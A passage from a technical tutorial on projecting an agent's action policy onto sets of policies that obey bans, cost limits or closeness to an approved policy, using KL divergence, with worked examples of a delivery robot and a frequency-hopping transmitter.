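Closing the park also happens to give an average cost of exactly 1.5, since 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.5. But its divergence is 0.693 nats, while the tilted policy meets the same limit with a divergence of 0.425 nats. By the Pythagorean identity, the difference of about 0.27 nats is the divergence between the renormalised policy and the tilted one. The tilted policy has the lower divergence because it keeps some trips through the park and moves more traffic to the road, where the cost to pedestrians is zero.

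The robot still enters the park on 13% of its deliveries. This may be a good outcome if the city is concerned with the general level of nuisance. But if the park contains a playground that no robot may enter, the policy fails, and a stricter limit is a poor way to fix it. The limit would have to drop to about 0.34 to cut the park's share to one delivery in a thousand, and the robot would then use the road for more than 70% of its deliveries. Banning the park removes all trips through it and leaves the other three routes in their original proportions.

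A limit on the average also permits some policies that are much worse than the tilted one, such as splitting the deliveries between the park and the road. Exponential tilting avoids such policies. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) proves that reweighting a policy by a factor that never increases with cost cannot raise the chance of exceeding any given cost. For the robot, tilting lowers the chance of a route that costs at least 2 from 0.80 to 0.45, and of one that costs at least 1 from 0.95 to 0.78, even though the limit applies only to the average.

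Keeping every action possible helps agents that are still learning, because an agent that never takes an action gets no new evidence about it. Chen and Zhou's transmitter estimates how well its learning methods perform by reweighting the results of the actions it takes. These estimates are unbiased only if the executed policy gives positive probability to every action that those methods might choose. Tilting preserves this condition, which a ban would violate for the forbidden actions.

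### Combining a ban with a limit

If the city closes the park and also limits the average cost to 1, the correct procedure is to remove the park, renormalise, and then tilt the result until its average cost is 1. Tilting the renormalised probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with λ = 0.90 gives 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31 for the cycle path, the pavement and the road. This policy is 0.93 nats from π.

The procedure works because, as the previous section showed, a policy's divergence from π differs from its divergence from the renormalised policy π_S by the same constant for every policy that obeys the ban. After excluding the park, the designer can therefore use π_S in place of π and solve an ordinary cost-limit problem on the three open routes.

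Doing the steps in the opposite order gives a different policy. Tilting π to an average cost of 1 requires λ = 1.11 and leaves 4% of the deliveries in the park. Removing them and renormalising gives 0.25, 0.37 and 0.38, with an average cost of 0.87. This policy complies, but it is 1.06 nats from π because the program calculated λ while the expensive park was still available, which makes the tilt stronger than necessary after the ban. The multiplication works in either order, so recalculating λ after the ban would correct the mistake.

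The wrong order can also produce a policy that exceeds the limit. Suppose the city closes the road instead, and τ = 1.5. Tilting first gives an average of 1.5, with 22% of the deliveries on the road. Removing the road then takes away the lowest-cost trips and raises the average to 1.92. A ban can also make a limit impossible to meet, because the average cost can't be lower than the lowest cost among the permissible actions.

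### Several limits at once

A robot may have to satisfy limits on noise, danger and delay together. With k limits, each with its own costs c_j(a) and threshold τ_j, the Lagrangian derivation goes through as before, and the projected policy has one multiplier per limit:

p*(a) ∝ π(a) exp( −λ₁c₁(a) − … − λ_k c_k(a) ).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The program now has to find k numbers, each zero or positive. It can do this by maximising

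g(λ₁, …, λ_k) = −Σ λ_j τ_j − log Σ π(a) exp( −Σ λ_j c_j(a) ),

which is the lower bound used earlier to check a single multiplier, extended to k of them. The slope of g in the direction of λ_j is the current average of cost j minus τ_j. An uphill step therefore raises the multipliers of limits that the policy exceeds and lowers those of limits with room to spare, as far as zero. *Entropy-Guided Multiplicative Updates* (2025), which treats the version with exact targets, shows that this function is concave, with a curvature given by the covariances between the costs. A concave function has no false peaks, so Newton's method, which uses the curvature to choose its steps, works well on it.

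The multipliers have to be found together because limits interact. Suppose the city also allows at most 10% of deliveries on the road. The base policy already meets this limit, sending only 5% there, but enforcing the pedestrian limit of 1.5 on its own would raise the road's share to 22%. With both limits in force, the projected policy is 0.08, 0.35, 0.47 and 0.10. The road limit then has a positive multiplier, and λ for the pedestrian limit rises from 0.70 to 0.98. *FRESH* (2026), which adjusts models of individual patients to agree with aggregate evidence, cautions that a multiplier of zero means only that a constraint has no effect given the others, and that a constraint the starting distribution already satisfies can have a large multiplier.

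#### Taking the constraints in turn

Another approach is to project onto one constraint at a time, cycling through the constraints repeatedly. Each step is a one-dimensional problem that bisection can solve. Kruithof used a procedure of this kind to rescale telephone tables, and Csiszár generalised such methods and proved their convergence in his 1975 paper.

If every constraint is an equality, repeatedly projecting onto each one in turn is enough to find the closest policy that satisfies them all. Suppose the first constraint requires the average cost to equal τ, and p₁ is the projection of π onto it. By the Pythagorean identity, D(p‖π) and D(p‖p₁) differ by the same constant for every policy p with that average cost, so replacing π with p₁ does not change which of these policies is closest. The same reasoning applies to each later projection. A multiplier for an equality can also be negative,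 so a later step can undo a tilt that went too far.

For limits, the identity has the extra term λ(τ − m(p)), which is larger for policies that stay further below the limit. Measuring closeness from p₁ therefore favors policies in proportion to how far they fall below the limit, and the final answer can be stricter than the rules require. *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* (2014) notes that cyclic projection generally does not find the closest point when the constraints are not equalities.

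For example, suppose the robot's average cost must be at most 1.5 and at most 5% of its deliveries may go through the park. Projecting onto the cost limit first gives the tilted policy from the table, which sends 13% of deliveries through the park. Projecting that policy onto the park limit reduces the park's share to 5% and scales up the other routes, which lowers the average cost to 1.26. Both limits now hold, so further rounds change nothing. The result is 0.63 nats from π, but the closest policy that meets both limits is only 0.51 nats away. That policy has probabilities of 0.05, 0.49, 0.32 and 0.14 and reaches both limits exactly. Starting with the park limit instead gives a third policy, 0.56 nats from π.

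Dykstra's algorithm, which Richard Dykstra introduced in 1983, fixes this by cancelling a limit's earlier tilt before projecting onto that limit again. After each projection, the program stores the ratio of each action's old probability to its new one. When it returns to the same limit, it multiplies the current policy by these ratios and then projects. Each visit therefore recalculates the limit's multiplier from scratch, given the current multipliers of the other limits.

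In the first round, the program sets λ for the robot's pedestrian limit to 0.70, as before. In the second round, it removes that tilt and finds that 0.48 is enough, because the park limit has already cut many of the high-cost trips. λ falls to 0.36 in the third round and approaches 0.27 in later rounds. The average cost is 1.26 after the first round, 1.39 after the second and 1.45 after the third, and it approaches 1.5.

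For convergence, *Drift-admissibility via Optimal Transport* (2026) requires closed, convex sets, a policy that satisfies all of them, and a projection with finite divergence. *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026) uses a version that also requires a compliant policy with every probability above zero. A ban violates that condition, and computing the stored ratio for a banned action would mean dividing by zero. The remedy is to apply all bans first, delete the banned actions from the list, and run the algorithm on the rest. According to *Regularized Optimal Transport and the Rot Mover's Distance* (2016), the program can omit the corrections when all the constraints are equalities.

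Maximising g directly is usually simpler when there are two or three limits. Dykstra's algorithm is more useful when the constraints are of different kinds and each is easy to project onto. *Distributionally-Constrained Policy Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Givchi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies the algorithm to agents that must keep the frequencies of their actions and of the situations they visit close to given values.

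### Staying close to an approved policy

A regulator may not have a cost for every action, but may have tested and approved one policy. It could then require the agent's policy to stay within a KL divergence δ of the approved policy r. The compliant set, known as a KL ball, contains every policy p with D(p‖r) ≤ δ. It is convex, but its boundary is curved, so the formula for a cost limit does not apply directly.

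With a Lagrange multiplier λ, minimising D(p‖π) + λD(p‖r) gives a policy proportional to π(a)^s r(a)^(1−s), where s = 1/(1 + λ). This policy is a weighted geometric mean of the two probabilities for each action, renormalised, so the path it follows from r to π as s goes from 0 to 1 is called the geometric path. The projected policy is the point where this path crosses the boundary of the ball.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove this for policies that give every action positive probability. Write q_s for the point on the path at s. They show that D(q_s‖r) rises steadily from 0 to D(π‖r), at a rate of s times the variance of log(π(a)/r(a)) under q_s, so bisection finds the crossing. An identity then shows that the crossing is the closest point. For any policy p,

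D(p‖q_s) = s( D(p‖π) − D(q_s‖π) ) + (1 − s)( D(p‖r) − D(q_s‖r) ).

At the crossing, D(q_s‖r) = δ. If p is in the ball, D(p‖r) is at most δ, so the second term is zero or negative. Unless p = q_s, the left side is positive, so the first term must be positive and p is further from π than q_s is.

Suppose the city has approved the uniform policy u, which gives each route a probability of 0.25, and permits a divergence of 0.1. The base policy π is outside this ball because its divergence from u is 0.24. The path between u and π crosses the ball's boundary at s = 0.58, where the probabilities are 0.398, 0.297, 0.199 and 0.106. The routes are in the same order as under π, but their probabilities are closer together.

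Brodkey and colleagues use this projection in an algorithm that learns which of several responses a language model should give to different groups of users. After each comparison between two responses, the algorithm reweights the policies of the user's groups and projects any policy that is now outside the ball back onto it. In their experiments, the approved policy chose uniformly and δ was 0.5. In a test case with four coffees, a policy could therefore recommend a group's favourite at most about 73% of the time.

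If π is r tilted towards higher reward, so that π(a) ∝ r(a) exp(βR(a)) for some reward R, then moving along the geometric path towards r only lowers β, and the projection is r with a weaker tilt. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that the policy with the highest average reward inside a KL ball has exactly this form. So when this tilt has taken an agent's policy outside the ball around an approved policy r, projecting it back gives the policy with the highest average reward in the ball.

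A KL ball rules out any action the approved policy never takes, but it is much weaker against actions the policy takes very rarely. If the approved policy takes an action once in a million decisions, a ball with δ = 0.1 still contains policies that take it on 1.2% of decisions. A dangerous action of this kind therefore needs a separate ban.

### Frequency hopping under a risk limit

Chen and Zhou tested a cost limit in a simulated radio system. A transmitter sends data on one of 12 channels in each of 10,000 time slots, and a jammer attacks one channel per slot. The transmitter knows the probability that each channel will be attacked, but not which one the jammer has chosen. These probabilities are the costs, so a policy's average cost is its probability of choosing the attacked channel. Two learning methods, one that pools experience from all conditions and one that specialises, jointly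 produce the base policy. The version called D-PACT-Safe projects this policy in every slot onto the set of policies whose average cost is at most τ, using bisection to find λ.

Averaged over 20 random seeds, the jammer that exploited the transmitter's habits most hit it in 13.4% of slots without projection and 10.8% with projection at τ = 0.11. The transmitter's goodput, the rate at which it delivers usable data, fell from 3.236 to 3.104 megabits per second, which is 95.9% of the original rate. Chen and Zhou had chosen this limit in separate calibration runs because it had the lowest risk among the efficient settings that kept at least 95% of the goodput. The loss is therefore small partly because of how they chose the limit.

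| Limit τ | Goodput (Mbit/s) | Hit rate | Share of slots in which the projection was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.140 | 3.214 | 0.124 | 32% |
| 0.120 | 3.168 | 0.114 | 61% |
| 0.110 | 3.111 | 0.107 | 77% |
| 0.100 | 3.006 | 0.099 | 90% |
| 0.090 | 2.811 | 0.089 | 98% |
| 0.085 | 2.662 | 0.085 | nearly 100% |

Reducing the hit rate lowers the data rate more steeply as the limit tightens. Each percentage point off the hit rate lowers the data rate by about 0.06 megabits per second between τ = 0.14 and 0.11, and by about 0.20 between 0.11 and 0.085. A transmitter that chose channels uniformly at random would be hit in one slot out of 12, or 0.083, so the strictest setting gives up most of the benefit of predictable choices.

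The effect of the projection depends on the jammer. When the jammer attacked at random, every channel was equally risky and already within the limit, so the projection changed nothing. With a jammer that swept through the channels in order, the projection reduced the hit rate from 0.084 to 0.048 and raised the goodput from 3.568 to 3.697. Both improved because avoiding a jammed channel helps safety and performance, and the base policy had not been avoiding jammed channels as often as it could.

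In the calibration runs, the projected policy's hit probability never exceeded the limit by more than 10^−10, an excess determined by when the bisection stops, so the program solves the mathematical problem accurately. But the limit applies to the probability of a hit, and the fraction of transmissions hit in a finite run can exceed it by chance. In tests with eight channels and a limit of 0.1505, the average hit probability was 0.1489, but the fraction of transmissions hit was 0.1513. The limit also applies to each slot separately, so a transmitter that stays under it in one slot cannot carry the difference over to another. A later section discusses budgets that apply over time.

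The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates. If the estimate for each channel is wrong by at most ε, the true hit probability is at most τ + ε, because a policy's average error cannot exceed the largest error on any channel. An engineer who knows ε can restore the original guarantee by setting the limit to τ − ε, provided some channel's estimated risk is that low. The projection lowered the hit rate by 0.026, so with errors of that size the guarantee would allow about as many hits as occurred without the projection. The simulation supplied the exact probabilities, and its jammer could not react to the transmitter's policy in the current slot. Chen and Zhou have not yet tested the system on real radios or with learned risk estimates.

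## When the projection exists, when it is unique and which actions it keeps

The closed form for a ban assumed that the base policy sometimes takes a permissible action, and the one for a cost limit assumed that it sometimes takes an action with a low enough cost. A theorem in Csiszár's 1975 paper generalizes these assumptions. The base policy π has exactly one projected policy if the compliant set C is convex, is closed in total variation, and contains at least one policy with finite divergence from π. "Closed in total variation" means that if compliant policies come arbitrarily close to some policy in total variation distance, that policy also complies.

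For an agent with finitely many actions, every combination of bans and cost limits gives a convex, closed set of policies. The set is closed because average cost varies continuously with the policy, so a limit of policies with average cost at most τ also has average cost at most τ. The only requirement that can then fail is finite divergence, which an engineer can often check directly. For a ban, π must give some permissible action positive probability, and for a cost limit, it must give positive probability to some action with cost at most τ.

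### Why there is exactly one closest policy

Uniqueness follows from strict convexity: a mixture of two different policies has a smaller divergence from π than the same mixture of their divergences. For two policies p and q with finite divergence and their midpoint m = (p + q)/2,

D(p‖π) + D(q‖π) = 2D(m‖π) + D(p‖m) + D(q‖m).

The terms in log π and log m cancel because p + q = 2m. If p and q differ, the last two divergences are positive, so D(m‖π) is less than the average of D(p‖π) and D(q‖π). For example, when the park is closed, a robot that sends the park's traffic to the cycle path has a divergence of 0.78 nats, and one that sends it to the road has a divergence of 1.32. The average is 1.05, but a robot that splits the traffic evenly between the two has a divergence of 0.87.

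At most one compliant policy can have the smallest divergence. If two different policies tied, their midpoint would also comply, because C is convex, and it would be closer to π than either of them.

Csiszár uses the same identity to prove existence. Let V be the greatest lower bound on the divergence of compliant policies, and take a sequence of compliant policies whose divergences approach V. For two policies p and q far along the sequence, the left side of the identity is close to 2V. Their midpoint m complies, so 2D(m‖π) is at least 2V, and D(p‖m) and D(q‖m) must be close to 0. Pinsker's inequality then implies that p and q are almost identical. The sequence therefore converges to a single policy, which belongs to C because C is closed. Its divergence is at most V, because the KL divergence of the limit cannot exceed the limit of the divergences.

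Uniqueness also helps explain which solution some learning methods find. Several policies may earn the same maximum reward, and any mixture of them does too. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar, 2024) studies a method that adjusts how often each situation and action occur together. When several solutions are optimal, the method converges to the I-projection of its starting point onto the set of those solutions, so the starting point determines which one it finds.

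### What goes wrong without each condition

If the set of permissible policies is not convex, more than one can be closest to π. Suppose an agent has two actions, π gives each a probability of 0.5, and a rule requires the agent always to take the same action. The two compliant policies both have a divergence of log 2 from π, so neither is closer. Even without a tie, a small change in π can completely change the projection. If the base probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the closest policy always takes the first action, but it would always take the second if slight retraining swapped the two probabilities.

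A projection onto a closed, convex set changes continuously with π as long as π gives every action positive probability. Kojadinovic and Martini (2023) prove in *Copula-like inference for discrete bivariate distributions with rectangular supports* that the projection is also differentiable for tables with fixed row and column totals, like those Kruithof rescaled.

A rule that isn't convex may still have a single closest policy. If the delivery robot must choose one route and always use it, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that route's base probability, so the closest policy is to always take the park, the most probable route. Yu proves that a closest policy exists for any set, convex or not, that is closed in the weak topology. This is a stricter requirement than being closed in total variation, but the two are equivalent when there are finitely many actions, so in that case every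 set closed in total variation has a closest policy.

A set that isn't closed can lack a closest policy. Suppose the city requires an average cost strictly below 1.5. The robot could average 1.49, 1.499 or 1.4999, and its divergence would fall towards 0.425 nats, but every compliant policy has a closer one. Among policies that average at most 1.5, only the tilted policy that averages exactly 1.5 has a divergence of 0.425, and the rule excludes it. Changing "strictly below" to "at most" in the rule solves this.

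If every compliant policy has infinite divergence, KL divergence cannot rank them. This happens when the city closes all four routes and leaves only a ferry and a tram, which the robot has never used.

The problem can be harder to spot when a rule sets quotas. Suppose half the robot's customers live in the north, and the robot reaches them only by the park and the cycle path. If the city assigns 60% of all deliveries to the pavement and the road, the quotas can't be met, because only southern deliveries use those routes and they make up half the total. Kojadinovic and Martini restate a general test for such tables. For any group of rows and any group of columns that meet only in empty cells, the total for those rows must not exceed the total for the remaining columns. Here the northern row totals 0.5, but the park and cycle path columns total only 0.4, so there is no projection.

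### Infinitely many actions

With infinitely many actions, even a rule stated with "at least" may have no closest policy. Suppose the robot pauses at each crossing for a whole number of seconds, with no upper limit, and the probability of pausing for n seconds is proportional to 1/n³. The average pause is about 1.37 seconds, but a new norm requires an average of at least 2.

The robot could comply by following π at nearly every crossing and pausing for 1,000 seconds at about one crossing in 1,600. This policy's divergence from π is only 0.008 nats. With pauses of a million seconds at about one crossing in 1.6 million, the divergence falls to 0.00002. It can be arbitrarily small but never zero, because only π has zero divergence from itself and π doesn't comply. The set of compliant policies isn't closed, because these policies converge to π in total variation while their averages stay at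 2.

Tilting can't raise the average here, because it would have to multiply each probability by exp(λn) with λ > 0, and the sum of exp(λn)/n³ is infinite for every such λ. Yu's duality theorem therefore gives zero as the greatest lower bound on the KL divergence, and the dual problem attains this value at λ = 0.

The difficulty comes from the heavy tail of π, meaning that very long pauses are not rare enough. If the probability of an n-second pause were 1/2ⁿ, the average would be 2 seconds, and a norm requiring an average of at least 3 seconds would have an ordinary projection, with probabilities (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ⁻¹ and a divergence of 0.17 nats. Csiszár proves that, for rules that fix averages exactly, a projection of exponential form exists for every target strictly inside the range that policies at finite divergence can reach, provided the tilts with a finite sum form an open set. This condition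 holds for 1/2ⁿ, where the sum is finite when λ is below log 2, but fails for 1/n³, where the sum is finite when λ is at most zero and the set therefore includes its endpoint.

An upper limit on the average of a non-negative cost doesn't have this problem, even if the costs are unbounded, because a tiny probability of an enormous cost can raise the average but not lower it. Suppose a sequence of policies, each with an average cost of at most τ, converges to a policy p in total variation. If we cap the costs at some K, the capped average under p is the limit of the capped averages along the sequence, so it is at most τ. This holds for every K, so the uncapped average under p is also at most τ. The set of compliant policies is therefore closed, and a projection exists whenever some compliant policy has finite divergence.

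A designer who needs a lower limit can prevent the escape to extreme actions. The simplest way is to set a maximum pause, which makes the number of actions finite. Tabri (2022), in *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models*, proves that a milder condition is enough: a bound on the average of the quantity raised to a power slightly above 1. For the robot, the designer could require the average of n^1.5 to be at most 5. This average is about 2.2 under π but about 22 under the policy with occasional 1,000-second pauses, so that policy no longer complies. Always pausing for 2 seconds meets both requirements at finite divergence, so a projection exists. Tabri's result allows infinitely many limits on averages at once. The proof shows that the set of compliant policies is closed and then applies Csiszár's theorem, so the set doesn't have to be compact, which would be a severe restriction.

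### The generalised I-projection

Compliant policies whose divergences approach the lower bound converge to a single policy, even when no compliant policy is closest. The existence proof shows this because it needs C to be closed only in the last step, which places the limit inside C. The limit is called the generalised I-projection, a term in the title of *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984). Léonard (2007), in *Entropic Projections and Dominating Points*, credits Csiszár with discovering that the limit can lie outside the set.

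For the strict limit of 1.5, the generalised projection is the tilted policy that averages exactly 1.5, which a city would probably accept. For the pauses with probabilities proportional to 1/n³, the generalised projection is π itself, which still averages 1.37 seconds and breaks the norm. A designer therefore needs to check that the generalised projection complies before using it.

The divergence of the generalised projection can also be below the lower bound for compliant policies. Suppose the base probabilities of the pauses are proportional to e⁻ⁿ/n³, and the norm again requires an average of 2 seconds. Tilting now works up to λ = 1, where the probabilities are proportional to 1/n³ and the average is 1.37 seconds. Any stronger tilt gives an infinite sum. The policy at λ = 1 is the generalised projection, with a divergence of 0.24 nats, but compliant policies cannot get below 0.87. Policies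 that approach this bound use rare, enormous pauses to raise the average from 1.37 to 2, and these pauses still add 0.63 nats to the divergence as their probability goes to zero. Léonard analyses this gap in general and shows that it can arise when exponentials of the constrained quantity have finite averages for some rates of growth but not for all.

### Which actions the projected policy keeps

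The projected policy p* takes only actions that π takes. It keeps every action that at least one compliant policy with finite divergence from π takes. The tutorial by Csiszár and Shields proves this for finitely many actions.

Suppose a compliant policy p takes an action a that p* never takes. Mixing a small share t of p into p* adds the term t p(a) log( t p(a)/π(a) ) to the divergence. The logarithm tends to −∞ as t shrinks, so the term lowers the divergence by much more than t. Actions that p* already takes change the divergence only roughly in proportion to t. For small enough t, the mixture is therefore closer to π than p* is, which contradicts the definition of p*.

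Even a 1% mixture shows the effect. Closing the park produces a policy with an average cost of 1.5 and a divergence of 0.693 nats. A second policy with the same average cost takes the park with probability 0.375 and the road with probability 0.625, and its divergence is 1.47 nats. Mixing 1% of the second policy into the first still lowers the divergence from 0.693 to 0.669 nats.

A single cost limit above the lowest cost in π's support therefore removes no action from the policy. A robot that nearly always took the lowest-cost route and occasionally took each of the others would comply, so p* must take all of them. The exponential tilting formula already implied this for cost limits, but the support theorem covers any closed, convex rule. If some policy that satisfies the rule and has finite divergence from π takes a dangerous action, the projected policy takes it too, perhaps rarely. Projecting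 by chi-squared divergence doesn't guarantee this, because the divergence's slope stays finite as a probability approaches zero, so it can drop the park route under a strict cost limit.

The finite-divergence condition also affects which actions the projected policy keeps. Suppose the city allows park deliveries only if at least as many go by ferry. Compliant policies can use the park, but only if they also use the ferry, which π never does. All such policies have infinite divergence, so the projected policy drops the park even though the rule doesn't ban it.

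Quotas can remove actions in a similar way. If the city required exactly half of all deliveries to use the pavement or the road, deliveries to the southern customers would have to make up all of that half, so none of them could go through the park or along the cycle path.

### The Pythagorean inequality

For every compliant policy p,

D(p‖π) ≥ D(p‖p*) + D(p*‖π).

If D(p‖π) is infinite, this holds automatically. Otherwise, move a share t of the way from p* to p. The mixture complies, so its divergence from π cannot be less than that of p*, and the slope of the divergence at t = 0 cannot be negative. That slope is

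Σ ( p(a) − p*(a) ) log( p*(a)/π(a) ) ≥ 0.

The part of the sum with p*(a) is D(p*‖π), and the part with p(a) equals D(p‖π) − D(p‖p*), which gives the inequality. Conversely, if some compliant policy p* satisfies the inequality for every compliant p, then p* is the projection, because D(p‖p*) is never negative.

With a cost limit of 1.5, the two sides are equal for the renormalised policy with the park closed, as shown in the previous section (0.693 = 0.425 + 0.269, up to rounding). For "always take the pavement", which has an average cost of 1, the left side is 1.90 and the right side is 1.12 + 0.42 = 1.55, up to rounding. The gap of 0.35 is λ times the unused half-unit of cost. Csiszár proves that equality holds for every compliant policy if each line from a compliant policy to p* can continue a little beyond p* without leaving C. This condition holds for bans and, with finitely many actions,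 for exact targets on averages.

The inequality gives another reason to project if some compliant policy is ideal but the designer doesn't know which. Projection lowers the divergence of any compliant policy p from the agent's policy by at least D(p*‖π). If "always take the pavement" were ideal, its divergence would fall from 1.90 to 1.12. However, a lower divergence doesn't guarantee a higher reward.

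It also limits the error from stopping a computation early. If a program returns a compliant policy p whose divergence from π is within 0.001 nats of the minimum, then D(p‖p*) is at most 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the probabilities under p and p* add up to at most 0.045, so no single probability is off by more than about 0.022.

In ordinary geometry, every point on the line between a point and its projection has the same projection, but Csiszár warns that this need not hold for KL divergence. Suppose an operator phases in the limit of 1.5 by first using an even mixture of π and the tilted policy, and then projects that mixture. The robot then takes the park on 15% of deliveries, instead of the 13% it would if π were projected directly. Tilting π at half strength before projecting would still give 13%. Under a ban, an even mixture of π and the renormalised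 policy still projects to the renormalised policy, because mixing keeps the permissible actions in the same proportions.

### When the base policy never takes a permissible action

When only the unused ferry and tram remain open, the designer has to supply information that π lacks. One remedy is to mix in a uniform policy u, replacing π with (1 − ε)π + εu for some small ε. Every action then has positive probability, and renormalising gives the ferry and the tram one half each, whatever the value of ε, because ε cancels. This treats all the unused permissible actions as equally good and, like equal sharing, depends on how finely the designer lists them.

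Mixing also changes policies that could be projected without it. With six routes, ε = 0.01 and only the park closed, the robot would send 0.3% of its deliveries by ferry and 0.3% by tram. To avoid this, the designer can renormalise π over S whenever π(S) is positive and use the uniform policy over S only when π(S) is zero. The projected mixture approaches the same result as ε shrinks to zero.

Letting ε shrink to zero gives a sensible answer for some cost limits. Suppose the city closes the road and sets τ = 0.5, the tram isn't available, and the ferry has a cost of zero. The lowest-cost route that π still uses is the pavement, with a cost of 1, so every compliant policy must send at least half its deliveries by ferry. As ε shrinks, each delivery by ferry adds more to the divergence, so in the limit the projection sends only the required half by ferry and the rest by pavement.

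Another remedy is a designated fallback, such as waiting or returning to the depot. The fallback must be permissible wherever the agent might need it, and someone must have checked its consequences there. Waiting may be harmless on a pavement but dangerous on a railway crossing. Redirection also works here if the designer has a trustworthy measure of similarity.

Statisticians sometimes rule this problem out by assumption. In the statistical part of their paper, Kojadinovic and Martini require every cell of the underlying table to have positive probability, so that the projections they need exist. A neural network with a softmax output satisfies this assumption automatically in theory, but the probabilities may be too small to be meaningful. If two permissible actions have base probabilities of 9 and 1 in ten billion, renormalisation turns them into 0.9 and 0.1, even though the difference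 may not reflect anything the network learned in training. The divergence of 20.7 nats is a sign of this problem. An engineer could make the program use a fallback or request a human decision whenever the divergence exceeds 7 nats, which under a ban means that π takes a permissible action less than once in a thousand decisions.

### The reverse projection

If π breaks a ban, D(π‖p) is infinite for every p that obeys it, so there is no reverse projection. If the rule caps the park's share instead of banning the park, D(π‖p) can be finite. The reverse projection then reduces the park's share to the cap and scales up the other routes in proportion, as the I-projection does. As the cap approaches zero, both projections approach the renormalised policy, but D(π‖p) grows without bound.

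Under a cost limit the two projections differ. If π exceeds the limit and sometimes takes an action that costs less than τ, the reverse projection is

q(a) = π(a) / ( 1 + λ( c(a) − τ ) ),

where λ is the positive number that makes the probabilities add up to one while every denominator stays positive. The Lagrangian method gives this form, and a short calculation proves that it is optimal. For any compliant policy p, the inequality log x ≤ x − 1 gives

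D(π‖q) − D(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log( p(a)/q(a) ) ≤ Σ π(a)p(a)/q(a) − 1 ≤ λ( m(p) − τ ) ≤ 0,

where m(p) is the average cost of p. No compliant policy can therefore have a smaller reverse divergence than q.

For the robot with τ = 1.5, λ is 0.57. The table compares the two projections, with rounded figures.

| Policy | Park | Cycle path | Pavement | Road | D(p‖π) | D(π‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-projection | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
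| Reverse projection | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The reverse projection keeps more trips through the park than the I-projection and offsets them with many more on the road. D(π‖p) weights each action by its base probability, so it rises steeply when the new policy gives a probability near zero to an action that was common under the old one. The difference between the projections grows as the limit tightens. At τ = 0.5, the reverse projection still sends 6.6% of deliveries through the park, compared with 0.4% for the I-projection. The reverse projection is therefore a poor choice when the actions that count most against the limit are also the ones a designer most wants to avoid.

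The reverse projection suits a different question, which is which compliant policy would best explain a record of the base policy's behaviour. A record of 100 deliveries in exactly the proportions of π is about 3,600 times as likely under the reverse projection as under the I-projection. Grendar's *Conditioning by Rare Sources* (2006) proves a Bayesian counterpart of Sanov's theorem for this kind of question. As evidence accumulates, the posterior probability within a convex, closed set of possible sources concentrates on the reverse projection, which Grendar calls an L-projection.

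According to the tutorial by Csiszár and Shields, a reverse projection onto a closed, convex set exists if some compliant policy takes every action that π takes. It is guaranteed to be unique if, in addition, no compliant policy takes any other action. A reverse projection can introduce actions that π never takes. For example, a robot that always used the park would have no I-projection for τ = 1.5, because each of its trips costs at least 4. Its reverse projection would keep 37.5% of the deliveries in the park and move the rest to routes with a cost of zero. If both the road and the ferry cost nothing, the reverse projection would not be unique, because every split of the moved deliveries between them would give the same reverse divergence of 0.98 nats.

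## What projection costs in reward, for one agent and for several

The projected policy is the compliant policy closest to π, but it may not earn the most reward. Suppose a delivery earns the robot 10 points through the park, 4 along the cycle path, 6 on the pavement and 1 on the road. The base policy earns 7.15 on average. After the city closes the park, the projected policy earns an average of 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.3, while a robot that always took the pavement would earn 6.

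Projection loses reward because it depends only on the base probabilities, not on the rewards. The base policy takes the cycle path twice as often as the pavement, although the pavement has the higher reward, and renormalisation preserves that ratio. Always taking the pavement avoids this loss, but its KL divergence from π is 1.90 nats, compared with 0.69 for the projected policy.

The same happens under a cost limit. With τ = 1.5, the tilted policy earns 4.79, while the best compliant policy earns 6.67 by taking the pavement on five deliveries out of six and the park on the rest. The best compliant policy goes through the park more often than the tilted policy does (17% of deliveries against 13%) because the park's reward is high enough to justify its cost.

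### How much reward projection can lose

A designer who doesn't know the rewards can still limit the loss by knowing their range w, the highest reward minus the lowest. Write E_p[r] for the average reward under a policy p. The change in average reward is

E_p[r] − E_π[r] = Σ ( p(a) − π(a) ) r(a).

Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves this sum unchanged, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. If the constant is the midpoint of the range, no reward is then further than w/2 from zero. Therefore

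|E_p[r] − E_π[r]| ≤ (w/2) Σ |p(a) − π(a)| ≤ w √( D(p‖π)/2 ),

where the last step is Pinsker's inequality. Chen and Zhou use this bound to cap what their risk projection can cost the transmitter in each time slot.

The middle expression is w times the total variation distance. For a ban, that distance is 1 − π(S), so the loss is at most w(1 − π(S)), which is at least as tight as the square-root bound. When the park closes, w = 9, this bound is 4.5, the square-root bound is 5.3, and the actual loss is 2.85. The bounds differ more for severe bans. If the robot may use only the road, the square-root bound is 11.0, which is useless because no change in policy can alter the average reward by more than 9. The other bound is 8.55, and the actual loss is 6.15.

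A ban also has an exact formula. The base policy's average reward is a weighted average of what it earns on permissible actions and what it earns on forbidden ones, so

loss = (1 − π(S)) × (average reward of the forbidden actions − average reward of the permissible ones),

with both averages taken in the base proportions. For the park this gives 0.5 × (10 − 4.3) = 2.85. If the forbidden actions earned less than the others, the loss is negative and projection raises the reward.

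Some rewards have no finite range. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that a bound proportional to √D still holds for improvements in reward if the rewards are sub-Gaussian under the base policy, meaning extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. With heavier tails, the bound has an additional term proportional to D, so a small divergence allows a larger change.

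All these bounds compare the projected policy with π. If π earns at least as much as every compliant policy, they also limit how far the projected policy falls short of the best compliant one. That condition holds here, since π earns 7.15 and the best compliant policy earns 6. The bounds don't help when π is a poor policy. A robot that nearly always used the road would lose almost nothing when the park closed, but it would still earn about 5 points less than it could on the pavement.

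### When projecting and optimising agree

A common compromise between reward and closeness is KL-regularised choice, which selects the policy with the highest value of

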